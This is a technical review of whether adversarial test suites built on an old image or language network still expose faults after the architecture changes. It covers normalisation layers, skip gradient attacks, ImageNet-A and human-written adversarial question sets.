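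LIGS is indirect evidence about features because it measures how bumpy the loss is, and a bumpy loss could make a network's tests transfer poorly whatever patterns the network has learned. Two experiments with altered training data are more convincing. The first repeated the random-label version of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 without batch normalisation never did better than guessing, while one with it began to learn after about 25 passes through the data.

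In the second experiment, the visible content of each image pointed to one class and the faint patterns pointed to another. The normalised network at first classified images by their visible content, with about 80% agreement, but later mostly switched to the faint patterns. The network without normalisation used the visible content throughout. It trained successfully here without using the faint patterns, which suggests that its failure in the first experiment was not due to a general difficulty with training.

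If networks learn more robust features first, a partly trained network should be a good source of tests. The researchers found that transfer from a ResNet-18 rose sharply in the first epochs of training and then gradually declined. A team could therefore keep an early checkpoint of the old network and use it to generate some of its tests.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order for natural corruptions such as noise and blur. Freezing the early layers of a ResNet-50 partway through training raised its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%. In *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024), however, longer training made networks without batch normalisation more resistant to attack, though it didn't help networks with batch normalisation.

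### Do the two feature accounts conflict?

Ilyas and colleagues explain that tests transfer because separately trained networks share non-robust features. Benz and colleagues find that tests transfer less well when the network used to generate them relies more on non-robust features. These claims are compatible because transfer depends on how much the two networks' features overlap, and a network can use more non-robust features while sharing a smaller proportion of them with the other network.

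Robustness is also a matter of degree. The ResNet-50 without normalisation had almost no resistance to perturbations of 1/255, so by the standard of an ordinary test suite it also relies heavily on non-robust features. Networks with and without normalisation probably differ in how fragile those features are. The accounts are consistent if the less fragile features are the ones that most networks learn.

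Experiments with slightly resistant sources support this. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), untargeted tests transferred best from a source trained adversarially with a very small budget, and less well as that budget grew. Targeted tests improved greatly. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that tests from slightly resistant convolutional sources also transfer better to transformer targets. A little resistance removes the most fragile features from the source. With too much, the source may rely mainly on features that a small change can't reverse, so the attack has few features it can exploit.

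Tests built on a network with normalisation layers can still transfer well. Benz and colleagues also built I-FGSM tests on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that kept its batch normalisation, and 96.5% of them fooled Inception-v3, compared with 72.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50 without normalisation. The features a source network learns therefore seem to matter more than whether it has normalisation layers.

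The VGG results also fit this explanation. If a normalised network learns the sturdier patterns plus some very fragile ones, tests aimed at the sturdier patterns should work on networks with or without normalisation, while tests aimed at the fragile ones should lose more of their effect when the new version has none.

Memorisation could produce much the same results. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) reports that all four types of normalisation increased memorisation in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with some labels corrupted. Layer normalisation had a similar effect in a vision transformer. Memorising wrong labels made Nakkiran's network easy to fool, so normalisation might add bugs by increasing memorisation. Those bugs would make a network easier to attack directly and its tests less likely to transfer. Retraining the network could separate the two explanations,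 because the retrained copies should share its fragile features but not its bugs.

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, propose a cause that doesn't depend on what a network has learned. They prove that, for some choices of weights, a normalised network with $m$ layers can enlarge a change to its input by a factor of at least $Ce^{am}$, where $C$ and $a$ are positive constants. This holds even if no weight matrix enlarges its input. The proof compares two almost identical inputs, one with no component in some direction and one with a very small component in that direction. Repeated normalisation enlarges the small component until the outputs are far apart.

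Randomly chosen pairs of nearby inputs showed no such growth. The proof also assumes that each layer calculates its statistics from the current input, whereas a deployed network with batch normalisation uses stored ones. When the researchers added noise in experiments on trained networks, accuracy often fell more sharply with batch normalisation than without it. Noise experiments can't show whether an old and a new network are sensitive in the same directions, which a frozen suite depends on.

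### Transformers without normalisation

Most transformers use layer normalisation, but recent designs can do without it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced each normalisation layer with dynamic tanh (DyT):

$$\mathrm{DyT}(z) = \gamma\,\tanh(\alpha z) + \beta$$

The network learns α, γ and β. The tanh function keeps small values nearly proportional and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. It uses no mean or variance, so each output depends on only one input value. Transformers with DyT were at least as accurate as normalised ones. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) replaces tanh with a similar S-shaped curve, the error function, and reports better results than both layer normalisation and DyT.

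No published study appears to have run the same adversarial test suite before and after a change to the normalisation layers. In the nearest work, *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) analyses untrained networks, and a related post, *Normalization-free transformers are subcritical, Part 2*, reports that gradients grow much faster through the layers of normalisation-free transformers than through those of a standard transformer. That could affect training, but it doesn't show how closely the input gradients of two trained networks agree.

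Recent work on batch normalisation also leaves this question open. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that removing the batch normalisation layers made networks more resistant to attack but noticeably less accurate. Zeise and Vlaar, in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, studied how different ways of training these layers affect resistance. Both papers concern the vulnerability of the network itself, not whether tests built on an earlier version still find faults.

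A team could measure the effect by training two versions of a vision transformer, one with layer normalisation and one with DyT, then running each version's tests on the other, with the usual retrained copies as controls. The VGG results are a weak guide to the outcome. Convolutional networks usually lost accuracy without batch normalisation, perhaps because they failed to learn some of the faint patterns. DyT transformers don't lose accuracy, so they may have learned those patterns, and an old suite might then remain more effective than it did in the VGGs.

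## Why do some vulnerabilities persist through residual connections?

Adversarial tests transfer better to a new network when the attack relies more on the gradient that flows through the old network's residual connections. This is true even when the new network has no residual connections, so they can't explain why the weakness persists there. ResNets and transformers both have residual connections, and most upgrades keep them. It is plausible that the connections help weaknesses persist in those cases, but this evidence doesn't establish that.

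### The gradient as a sum of paths

If $z_{i-1}$ is the input to residual block $i$ and $f_i$ is the block's learned correction, the output is

$$z_i = z_{i-1} + f_i(z_{i-1})$$

Suppose for now that each $z$ is a single number. A small change to the block's input changes its output by $1 + f_i'$ times as much. The 1 comes from the residual connection (or skip connection), and $f_i'$ is the derivative of the correction. The chain rule multiplies these factors, so in a network with $n$ blocks the gradient of the loss $L$ is

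$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_n}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+f_i'\big)$$

With two blocks, the product expands to

$$(1+f_1')(1+f_2') = 1 + f_1' + f_2' + f_1'f_2'$$

Each term is one path for the gradient. The first path skips both corrections, the next two pass through one correction each, and the last passes through both. Every extra block doubles the number of paths, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths. In a real network, each $z$ is a large array, $f_i'$ is a matrix and the 1 is the identity matrix. The order of multiplication then matters, but the expansion has the same form.

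Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured how much gradient paths of different lengths carry. Their network had 54 blocks, and more than 95% of its paths passed through 19 to 35 corrections. They ran images forward through the whole network, then sent the gradient back through $k$ randomly chosen corrections and through the skip connections of all the other blocks. The size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially as $k$ grew. After accounting for the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all the gradient came from paths with 5 to 17 corrections, which make up 0.45% of all paths. This calculation adds up the sizes of the gradients and ignores their directions, so it still counts paths whose gradients cancel each other out.

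They also removed the correction from one block of a trained network and left the skip connection in place. Accuracy barely changed, except at the few blocks that shrink the grid of features. When they deleted any one layer of a 15-layer VGG, which has a single route from input to output, accuracy dropped to the level of guessing. Removing $d$ of $n$ blocks leaves this fraction of the paths that pass through $x$ corrections:

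$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}$$

Removing one block of 54 destroys half of all paths, but 91% of the paths that go through only 5 blocks survive, as do 69% of those that go through 17. Trimming a block from a trained ResNet without retraining would therefore preserve most of the paths that carry the gradient, and probably most of the network's old failures, but Veit and colleagues tested only ordinary accuracy. An upgrade also normally involves retraining, which changes the derivatives along every path.

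### The skip gradient method

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, used this structure to build tests that transfer better. Their skip gradient method multiplies the derivative of each correction by a constant γ between 0 and 1:

$$g_\gamma = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_n}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\gamma f_i'\big)$$

The contribution of a path through $k$ corrections is then multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a path through one correction keeps half its contribution, a path through five keeps about 3%, and a path through 17 keeps less than 0.001%. The path that skips every correction is unaffected. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the ordinary gradient.

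The change affects only the backward pass on the old network, so that network's outputs stay the same. An attack such as PGD uses $g_\gamma$ in place of the true gradient at each step, which takes no extra computation. The stored test is an ordinary image, and running it on the new network requires no gradients.

### A worked example with one input

For example, an old network might have a single input number and two blocks, whose corrections have derivatives of 0.5 and −1.4. If the loss rises by 1 for every unit that the final output rises, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (1 + 0.5) × (1 − 1.4) = −0.6, so an ordinary attack lowers the input. The four paths through the network contribute 1, 0.5, −1.4 and −0.7 to this gradient, and the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones.

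With γ = 0.5, the gradient becomes 1.25 × 0.3 = 0.375, and the attack raises the input instead. If the new network's corrections have derivatives of 0.2 and 0.1, its gradient is 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. The table uses a linear approximation to show how much each network's loss changes when an attack changes the input by 0.1.

| Network | True gradient | Ordinary test (input lowered) | Skip gradient test (input raised) |
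|---|---|---|---|
| Old | −0.6 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| New | +1.32 | −0.132 | +0.132 |

Only the skip gradient test raises the new network's loss, but it lowers the old network's loss, so it would never have got into a suite of inputs that the old network fails. This conflict arises because a single input value can only go up or down. An image has many thousands of values, so $g_\gamma$ can differ from the true gradient at many pixels and still lead to a change that fools the old network. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, PGD fooled the source network, a ResNet-152, on 99.91% of images with the true gradient and 99.87% with skip gradients.

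The method can also give the wrong direction for the new network. If the new derivatives were 0.5 and −1.6, the new gradient would be 1.5 × (−0.6) = −0.9, and only the ordinary test would carry over. In this one-number setting, a block reverses the sign of the ordinary gradient when its correction has a derivative below −1. With γ = 0.5, it reverses the sign of the skip gradient only when that derivative is below −2. Skip gradients therefore leave out many of the old network's reversals, which helps only if the new network doesn't have the same ones.

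The example also assumes that the two networks share a coordinate system and a gradient at the output. Separately trained networks may share neither. In an image classifier, the first skip connection starts after the stem, so it carries learned features rather than pixels, and channel 12 of the old network may be unrelated to channel 12 of the new one. Each network also has its own final layer, which determines how its features affect the loss. ResNets have learned layers on the skip path as well, wherever the feature grid changes size.

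The 1 in each factor is the same in every residual network, but the path that skips every correction can still give two networks quite different gradients at the pixels, so shared skip connections don't guarantee that their gradients align. Even this shortest path has to pass through the stem, which may be one reason the stem came second in Hwang and colleagues' ranking of design changes.

### Do skip gradients make tests transfer better?

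Wu and colleagues began with the last three blocks of a ResNet-18. At each block, they sent the gradient through either the skip connection or the correction. They used the resulting gradients to build I-FGSM tests, which they ran on VGG-19. When the gradient skipped the last two corrections, the failure rate rose from 52.52% to 62.10%. The tests were least effective when the gradient passed through all three corrections.

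They then applied the full method to eight source networks. All these experiments used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Every source network labelled the photographs correctly, but the target networks weren't required to, so the failure rates include some ordinary errors. This should have little effect on the difference between the two versions of the attack, because both start from the same photographs. The next table gives failure rates, in percent, for tests built on ResNet-152 with γ = 0.2.

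| Target | Has skip connections? | PGD | PGD with skip gradients | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | No | 45.03 | 79.90 | 34.87 |
| Inception-v3 | No | 26.56 | 57.22 | 30.66 |
| Inception-v4 | No | 21.03 | 48.57 | 27.54 |
| DenseNet-201 | Yes | 51.49 | 81.56 | 30.07 |
| SENet-154 | Yes | 29.35 | 61.83 | 32.48 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Yes | 19.10 | 45.44 | 26.34 |

The method adds at least 26 points on every target, and other groups have reproduced the improvement. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used only photographs that every target labelled correctly, so the failures they counted were not ordinary errors. With tests from a ResNet-50 and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, skip gradients raised the average failure rate on five targets from 38.64% to 52.12%. They reported the best result from nine values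 of γ, which slightly overstates the gain. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) found a smaller gain for a momentum attack on a ResNet-18, from 46.96% to 54.77% across seven targets.

Wu and colleagues found that the best value of γ depends mainly on the source network and hardly at all on the target. It was about 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets, whose layers receive the outputs of all earlier layers in the same dense block. A team building a frozen suite can therefore choose γ before the new architecture exists, by testing adversarial images made with the old network on any other network it has.

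### A follow-up with transformers

Three of the same researchers and new colleagues later tried the method with 35 attacks and more kinds of network, usually with γ = 0.6. They report that PGD tests generated on a ResNet-50 made VGG-16 fail 58.68% of the time when the attack used skip gradients, up from 45.00% without them. On ConViT-B, a vision transformer with some convolution-like behaviour built in, the failure rate nearly tripled, from 2.78% to 7.92%, but the model still got more than 90% of the tests right.

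These figures may not be reliable, because another number in the same row looks wrong. PGD with skip gradients is listed as fooling ResNet-152 on 99.98% of images, compared with 54.54% for ordinary PGD. Much stronger attacks score lower, including BSR, the block-shuffling attack, which fools VGG-16 far more often than PGD does but reaches 98.79% with skip gradients. Without skip gradients, the PI attack has almost the same success rates as PGD on every target, but adding them raises its rate on ResNet-152 only from 54.59% to 70.34%.

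The 2020 paper doesn't settle the matter, since it has no results for tests built on ResNet-50 and run on ResNet-152. Its figure of 99.87% for ResNet-152 comes from attacking that network directly. In the follow-up, the researchers may have accidentally used ResNet-152 as the source for the whole row, in which case the 58.68% and 7.92% don't come from tests built on ResNet-50 either. The follow-up's transformer results also seem to contain a copying error, since two different attacks have identical failure rates on all ten targets.

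The PI figures are more reliable. With skip gradients, PI's rate rose from 44.85% to 62.02% on VGG-16 and from 2.74% to 5.60% on ConViT-B. These figures support much the same conclusion, though the gain on the transformer is smaller.

Skip gradients also improved targeted tests. In one attack that works directly on the network's output scores, replacing the ordinary gradient with skip gradients raised the rate at which VGG-16 gave the chosen label from 37.90% to 63.49%. For ConViT-B, the rate rose from 3.41% to 10.82%. Skip gradients helped very little against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from *Fast is better than free*, where the rate for PGD rose from 21.25% to 22.40%.

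The method also helped less when the source was a transformer. Each transformer block has one skip connection around self-attention and another around a small fully connected network. With a ViT-B as the source, skip gradients raised PGD's success rate on VGG-16 from 16.34% to 21.04%. In a separate test on the last of these connections, blocking the gradient through self-attention helped more than blocking it through the fully connected part. The researchers suggest that self-attention picks up features more specific to one network. If so, a team replacing a transformer has particular reason to reduce the attention gradient when building its tests.

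### Skip connections or short paths?

Wu and colleagues describe their result as a security weakness of skip connections, but the target network doesn't need them for these tests to work. In the ResNet-152 table, the average gain was 31.0 points on the three targets without skip connections and 29.6 on the three with them, and the largest gain was on VGG-19, which has none. A comparison of six networks that differ in many other ways can't rule out a modest effect of skip connections in the target.

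Wu and colleagues also argue that a source network with more skip connections produces better tests. Within each of their families of networks, success rates rise with depth. Against Inception-v3, with γ = 0.5, skip gradient tests succeeded 36.71% of the time from ResNet-50, 38.38% from ResNet-101 and 44.84% from ResNet-152. But tests from ResNet-34, which has 16 blocks like ResNet-50, succeeded 43.43% of the time, almost as often as those from ResNet-152, which has 50. Wu and colleagues put ResNet-34 in a different family because its blocks have a simpler design. Even within a family, the networks with more skip connections are also deeper, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the connections from the effect of depth.

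The source model doesn't need skip connections either. Inception-v3 sends its features through several parallel branches and then joins the results. In a typical module, two branches have one convolutional layer, another has two and the longest has three. The follow-up study multiplied the gradient by γ at every convolutional layer, which gives the branches weights of γ, γ, γ² and γ³. PGD's success rate rose from 29.74% to 45.43% on VGG-16 and from 29.63% to 44.90% on Inception-v4. The benefit therefore seems to come from favouring short paths, and a skip connection is the extreme case of a short path. The best γ was about 0.6, higher than for ResNets. Every path through an Inception module has at least one convolutional layer, so a small γ weakens them all.

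Even short paths may not be the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues improved transfer from a VGG-19, in which every path passes through the same number of layers. Their method, linear backpropagation, computes gradients as if the later layers had no ReLUs, which normally block the gradient wherever they output zero. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, this raised the average failure rate on five other networks from 51.53% to 78.38%.

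They also tested the method on a ResNet-50. They scaled the gradient from each correction back to its normal size, because letting more gradient through the corrections would have reduced the share that came through the skip connections. The average failure rate was 75.53%, compared with 52.12% for skip gradients and 38.64% for ordinary I-FGSM. Combining the method with skip gradients raised the rate to 78.88%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require giving the skip connections extra weight, and the small gain from combining the two methods suggests that their effects partly overlap.

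These methods all replace the true gradient with a simpler one. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) describes the skip gradient method as a way to reduce overfitting to the source network. This fits an experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which a one-step attack on the source network itself succeeded more often with skip gradients than with the true gradient (FGSM), except at budgets below about 2/255. The corrections may add local detail to the gradient that is useful very close to the image but misleading further away and irrelevant to other networks. Tests from networks with a rough loss surface also transfer poorly, possibly for the same reason.

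Part of the gain may come from larger changes to the images. Both versions of PGD limited the change to any pixel value to 16, but the root-mean-square change was 6.29 for ordinary PGD and 7.71 with skip gradients, an increase of 23%. Size can't explain all of the gain, because the momentum attack made a larger average change of 12.55, but its tests from ResNet-152 fooled VGG-19 65.42% of the time, compared with 79.90% for skip gradients. A fairer comparison would rescale the ordinary PGD tests to the same average size before running them on the target.

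The researchers have also changed their explanation of what skip gradients capture. In 2020, they thought that skip connections expose low-level information, such as simple local patterns, that many networks use. In the follow-up, they suggested, based on gradient maps for a handful of photographs, that a smaller γ moves the attack from small spots to features spread across the image. The two explanations are compatible, since a pattern can be both low-level and widespread, but neither study tests them separately.

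### What the theory proves

The follow-up includes a proposition about why the method works. It measures how well an attack's direction matches the direction that moves an image away from typical examples of its class. If $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability density of inputs with label $y$, the measure is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert}\cdot \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)\right]$$

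Earlier work had linked higher values of this measure to better transfer. The idea is appealing for test suites because the data distribution isn't specific to any one network. If an attack makes an image atypical for its class, any network trained on the same data may misclassify it.

According to the proposition, some γ between 0 and 1 gives a value of $A$ at least as high as the ordinary gradient does. It applies to a network with two inputs, two outputs and a single residual block, $\hat{y} = x + g(x)$, and to an attack that follows the gradient of a hinge loss (which is zero once the score for the true class is high enough). The derivatives of $g$ must be small. Its second derivatives must be non-negative, and those taken twice with respect to the same input can't exceed the mixed ones. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a network meets these conditions.

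The proof also compares the ordinary gradient only with the limit as γ approaches zero, where the correction has no influence. It therefore shows that some amount of suppression is no worse than none, but not that the values used in the experiments, such as 0.5 or 0.6, are better. The proposition doesn't involve a second network, so it can't be used to predict whether a test will still find faults in a particular new design.

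### Removing the skip connections

None of these experiments removes the skip connections from a network and retrains it. Benz and colleagues did this while looking for design choices that affect LIGS, their measure of how steady a network's gradient is around an image. Removing the connections made almost no difference to LIGS in a 20-layer ResNet. In a 56-layer ResNet, it had a large effect early in training but only a marginal one by the end.

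This makes it less likely that skip connections help tests transfer by leading the old network to learn more robust features. Normalisation layers had a clear effect on the same measure, LIGS, and tests built on networks without them transferred better. But LIGS describes a single network, and two networks can have equally steady gradients that point in unrelated directions. The result therefore doesn't show whether removing skip connections from a new version would make it pass more of the old tests.

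Wu and colleagues' experiments don't answer that question either, because they change the gradient used to build the tests and keep the target networks fixed. Their results are a good reason to use skip gradients when building a suite on a ResNet, but not to expect that a new version with skip connections will keep more of the old faults than one without them.

A direct test would train the new architecture with and without skip connections, using the same data, recipe and set of seeds, and run two frozen suites on all the resulting networks. One suite would come from an old network with skip connections and the other from an old network without them. A depth of about 20 layers would be practical, since VGG-19 can learn well without skip connections. If the new version with skip connections fails more of both suites than the version without them, it may just be easier to fool. If it fails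 more only of the suite from the old network with skip connections, the shared design is probably helping those faults persist.

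## Do tests written by people or taken from natural data last longer?

Unaltered photographs and questions written by people are less closely tied to the old network than tests built from its gradients, and they still find many faults after retraining. A new ResNet-50 misclassified about 98% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, and retrained reading-comprehension networks failed 76% to 88% of the questions that people had written to fool earlier copies. Results vary much more after a change of architecture, and many of the new architectures also came with new training data.

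Developers collect such tests in two ways. Adversarial filtering runs a network on existing inputs and keeps the ones the network gets wrong. In model-in-the-loop writing, a person writes an input, sees the network's answer straight away and tries again until the answer is wrong. The writer can learn how that network tends to fail, so these tests may be more specific to it than filtered ones.

### Why strict filters make longer-lasting tests

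Some inputs fool nearly every copy of a design, while others fool one copy only because of its seed. Suppose a fraction $h$ of the candidate inputs is hard. Each copy of the network fails a hard input with probability $a$ and an easy one with a much smaller probability $b$. If $k$ independent copies must all fail an input before it enters the suite, the chance that a new copy also fails it is

$$\frac{h\,a^{k+1} + (1-h)\,b^{k+1}}{h\,a^{k} + (1-h)\,b^{k}}$$

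Suppose 10% of the candidates are hard, and a copy fails on a hard input with probability $a = 0.95$ and on an easy one with probability $b = 0.05$. If the filter keeps the inputs that one copy fails on, a new copy will fail on 66% of the resulting suite. If it keeps only the inputs that two copies both fail on, this rises to 93%, because two copies rarely fail on the same easy input.

ImageNet-A used a very strict filter, keeping a photograph only if two ResNet-50s each got all ten crops of it wrong. The two networks were closely related and the crops overlapped, so these were far from 20 independent checks. Still, when Hendrycks and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 from scratch, it got only 2.17% of the photographs right. They point out that filters for language datasets tend to be looser, removing the easiest examples and keeping those of medium difficulty. In one such dataset, the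 language model BERT's errors did not reliably carry over even to GPT-1, a weaker model.

### ImageNet-A on other architectures

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs of these classes right, so their usual error rate explains little of the failure rates below.

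| Network | Kind | Failure rate on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional | 98.2 |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 97.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 98.9 |
| ResNet-34 | Convolutional | 98.1 |
| ResNet-50 (newly trained) | Convolutional | 97.8 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 94.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 97.8 |
| Res2Net-50 | Convolutional | 85.4 |
| Res2Net-152 | Convolutional | 77.6 |
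| DeiT-tiny | Transformer | 92.8 |
| DeiT-small | Transformer | 80.9 |
| DeiT-base | Transformer | 71.8 |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 failed slightly more often than ResNet-50, even though the filter used ResNet-50s, so any disadvantage specific to that design must be small. The photographs seem to be hard for most networks of the period, and the larger networks in each family failed less often.

The researchers looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and noticed that networks often relied on an object's surroundings. The networks associated snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks and feeders with hummingbirds. Training photographs contain these associations, so a new architecture trained on the same photographs can easily learn them too.

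These scores date from around 2021 and can't show how well the suite works on today's image networks. Many of those networks were trained on much larger collections, which may include some of the test photographs, since Hendrycks and colleagues took the photographs from public sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist.

### Architecture or training data?

Hendrycks and colleagues also kept the ResNet-50 design fixed and changed its training. Pretraining on a dataset of scenes lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A to 1.56%. Several ways of distorting or mixing the training images helped a little. The best was CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and reached 7.3%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, with about 14 million labelled images, raised accuracy by 9 points to 11.41%, more than twice the gain from increasing the ResNet's depth from 50 layers to 152.

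The researchers conclude that better architectures help more than extra data. Their best evidence is Res2Net-50, which changes the inside of each residual block and reached 14.6% accuracy without the larger dataset. But they don't report using the same training recipe for Res2Net-50 and the ResNet-50, and the transformers were trained with a different one. DeiT's training included Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and Mixup alone raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 4 points. The researchers also didn't test an old and a new architecture, each with and without the larger dataset, which would show whether the two gains add up.

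Training on the suite itself did not help. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 80% of ImageNet-A still classified less than 2% of the remaining photographs correctly. A few thousand examples were evidently not enough for that architecture to learn to classify such photographs.

ImageNet-A can be compared only roughly with gradient-built suites. Retraining a ResNet-50 made about one in fifty ImageNet-A tests stop working, compared with about three in ten tests in the PGD suites of Hwang and colleagues. After a move to a vision transformer, however, the best gradient-built suite in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues still had a failure rate of 90.6%, higher than most of the transformer results in the table. The tests were also selected very differently. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only about one in a thousand dragonfly photographs, and PGD images filtered as strictly might also last longer.

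Models also need different repairs to pass the two kinds of suite. In the CIFAR-10 example from Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training eliminated nearly all failures on the frozen PGD suite. But on ImageNet-A, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from *Fast is better than free* classified only 1.68% of images correctly, slightly less than the ordinary ResNet-50.

### Questions written to beat a reading network

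In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked people to read a passage and write questions about it that a network would answer wrongly. The writer marked the correct answer in the passage, and the network then marked its own. If the two answers shared enough words, the network's answer counted as correct and the writer had to try again. The weakest network answered wrongly on 59% of attempts and the strongest on 44%.

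The researchers repeated this with three networks trained on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages. BiDAF is a recurrent network, which processes a passage word by word. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers that had already learned from large amounts of general text. Each of the three sets has 1,000 test questions. The next table gives the percentage of answers that did not exactly match the marked words. Each percentage is an average over ten retrained copies of the network, each with a different random seed.

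| Answered by | Ordinary SQuAD questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 43.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 91.7 |
| BERT | 25.2 | 53.6 | 75.6 | 82.7 |
| RoBERTa | 26.8 | 51.1 | 68.7 | 83.9 |
| A person | – | 37.4 | 36.1 | 41.3 |

An exact match is a harsh standard, since "New York" fails when the marked answer is "New York City", and this accounts for some of the human failures. The human row is therefore a better baseline than zero. (In a separate retraining experiment, BERT's rate on its own set was 81.1% instead of 75.6%.)

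A retrained BiDAF fails 88.4% of the questions written against BiDAF. BERT fails 53.6%, only 16 points above the human failure rate, so replacing BiDAF with BERT removes most of the faults the suite could detect. The replacement changes the architecture from recurrent to transformer, but it also adds pretraining on a large body of text, so either change could explain the drop.

RoBERTa has essentially the same architecture as BERT and differs mostly in training, since its developers trained it for longer and on more text. Moving from BERT to RoBERTa lowers the failure rate on the questions written against BERT by 7 points. BERT fails the questions written against RoBERTa about as often as a retrained RoBERTa does. Weaker networks also tend to fail the tests that stronger ones fail, but an upgrade seldom replaces a network with a weaker one.

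Bartolo and colleagues then added 10,000 training questions from each of the three sets to the SQuAD data. RoBERTa's failure rate on the questions written against it fell from 83.9% to 58.4%, with no change to its design. BERT's rate on its own set fell from 75.6% to 47.9%, but BiDAF's fell only from 88.4% to 82.9%. New training data can therefore make a large part of a suite obsolete, but how much depends on how well the network can learn from it.

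After this extra training, RoBERTa failed 40.2% of the questions written against BiDAF, close to the human rate of 37.4%. The researchers warn that sets built on weak models risk becoming outdated as tests, but these sets can still be useful for training. On the hardest set, a RoBERTa trained only on the questions written against BiDAF had an average word-overlap score of 39.9, almost as high as the 41.0 for one trained on questions written against RoBERTa itself.

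### Three rounds of harder sentences

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to natural language inference, in which a network reads a passage and decides whether a second sentence is true, false or neither. Writers saw the network's probabilities after each attempt. They had up to five attempts to fool a BERT model in the first round, and up to ten to fool RoBERTa models in each of the next two. Each RoBERTa had also been trained on data from the earlier rounds. A sentence could enter the test set only if at least two people agreed on its label.

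The table gives failure rates in percent. "Ordinary data" means two standard inference datasets, and "all data" adds a third dataset and the training sentences from all three rounds. XLNet is another pretrained transformer. Random guessing would give a failure rate of 66.7%.

| Network | Training | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
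| BERT | Ordinary data | 100 (itself) | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary data | 52.4 | 74.6 | 77.9 |
| BERT | All data | 42.6 | 51.7 | 56.5 |
| RoBERTa | All data | 26.2 | 51.1 | 55.6 |
| XLNet | All data | 32.4 | 49.3 | 51.7 |

The first-round suite still found many faults after the upgrade to RoBERTa, which failed 52.4% of its tests but only about 9% of an ordinary test set. The table doesn't include a retrained BERT, so we can't tell how much of the drop from BERT's 100% failure rate would have occurred just from retraining BERT with a new random seed.

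The bottom three rows compare networks with the same task training. RoBERTa beats BERT by 16 points on the round written against BERT, but by less than a point on the rounds written against RoBERTa. On ordinary sentences it leads by about 5 points. The gap between the two clearly depends on which network the writers were trying to fool.

### Are these suites unfair to the network that built them?

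Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this problem on a larger scale, with 18 language models and four datasets. They used an adversarial filter called AFLite. It takes one model's internal representation of each example and trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of these representations. Each example then gets a predictability score:

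$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions for example } i}{\text{number of predictions for example } i}$$

The filter removes examples that score above a threshold, trains new classifiers on the rest and repeats until there is little left to remove. The researchers ran it once for each of the 18 models and tested all the models on what remained.

A model usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter used representations from its own pretrained version. The researchers had fine-tuned the tested model separately from the one in the filter, so the penalty extends to other models built on the same pretrained base.

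When a team upgrades its network, this bias favors the new version. The old network fails every test by construction, and using a retrained copy as the baseline removes only part of that disadvantage, because the copy may share the old network's pretrained base. A new version with a different base avoids the disadvantage and may look more robust than it is. A new version that keeps the base and changes only the fine-tuning will fail more of the same tests.

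Phang and colleagues' results help answer the objection, because stronger filters made the datasets harder for nearly all the models, not just the one used in the filter. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on a dataset where most had scored between 80% and 90%. Scores were then so close together that a few answers could move a model several places, so some of the changes in ranking were noise. A filter based on several different models might also spread the penalty more evenly, though it would take more computation.

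Nie and colleagues had tried a limited version of that remedy. In the second and third rounds, the writers tried to fool a model chosen at random from several RoBERTas with different seeds. The resulting sentences still pushed RoBERTa's accuracy well below chance, which they took as a sign that the writers had found weaknesses of the whole model class. Using several seeds helps a suite keep finding faults after retraining, but it doesn't make a comparison between RoBERTa and another class of model fairer.

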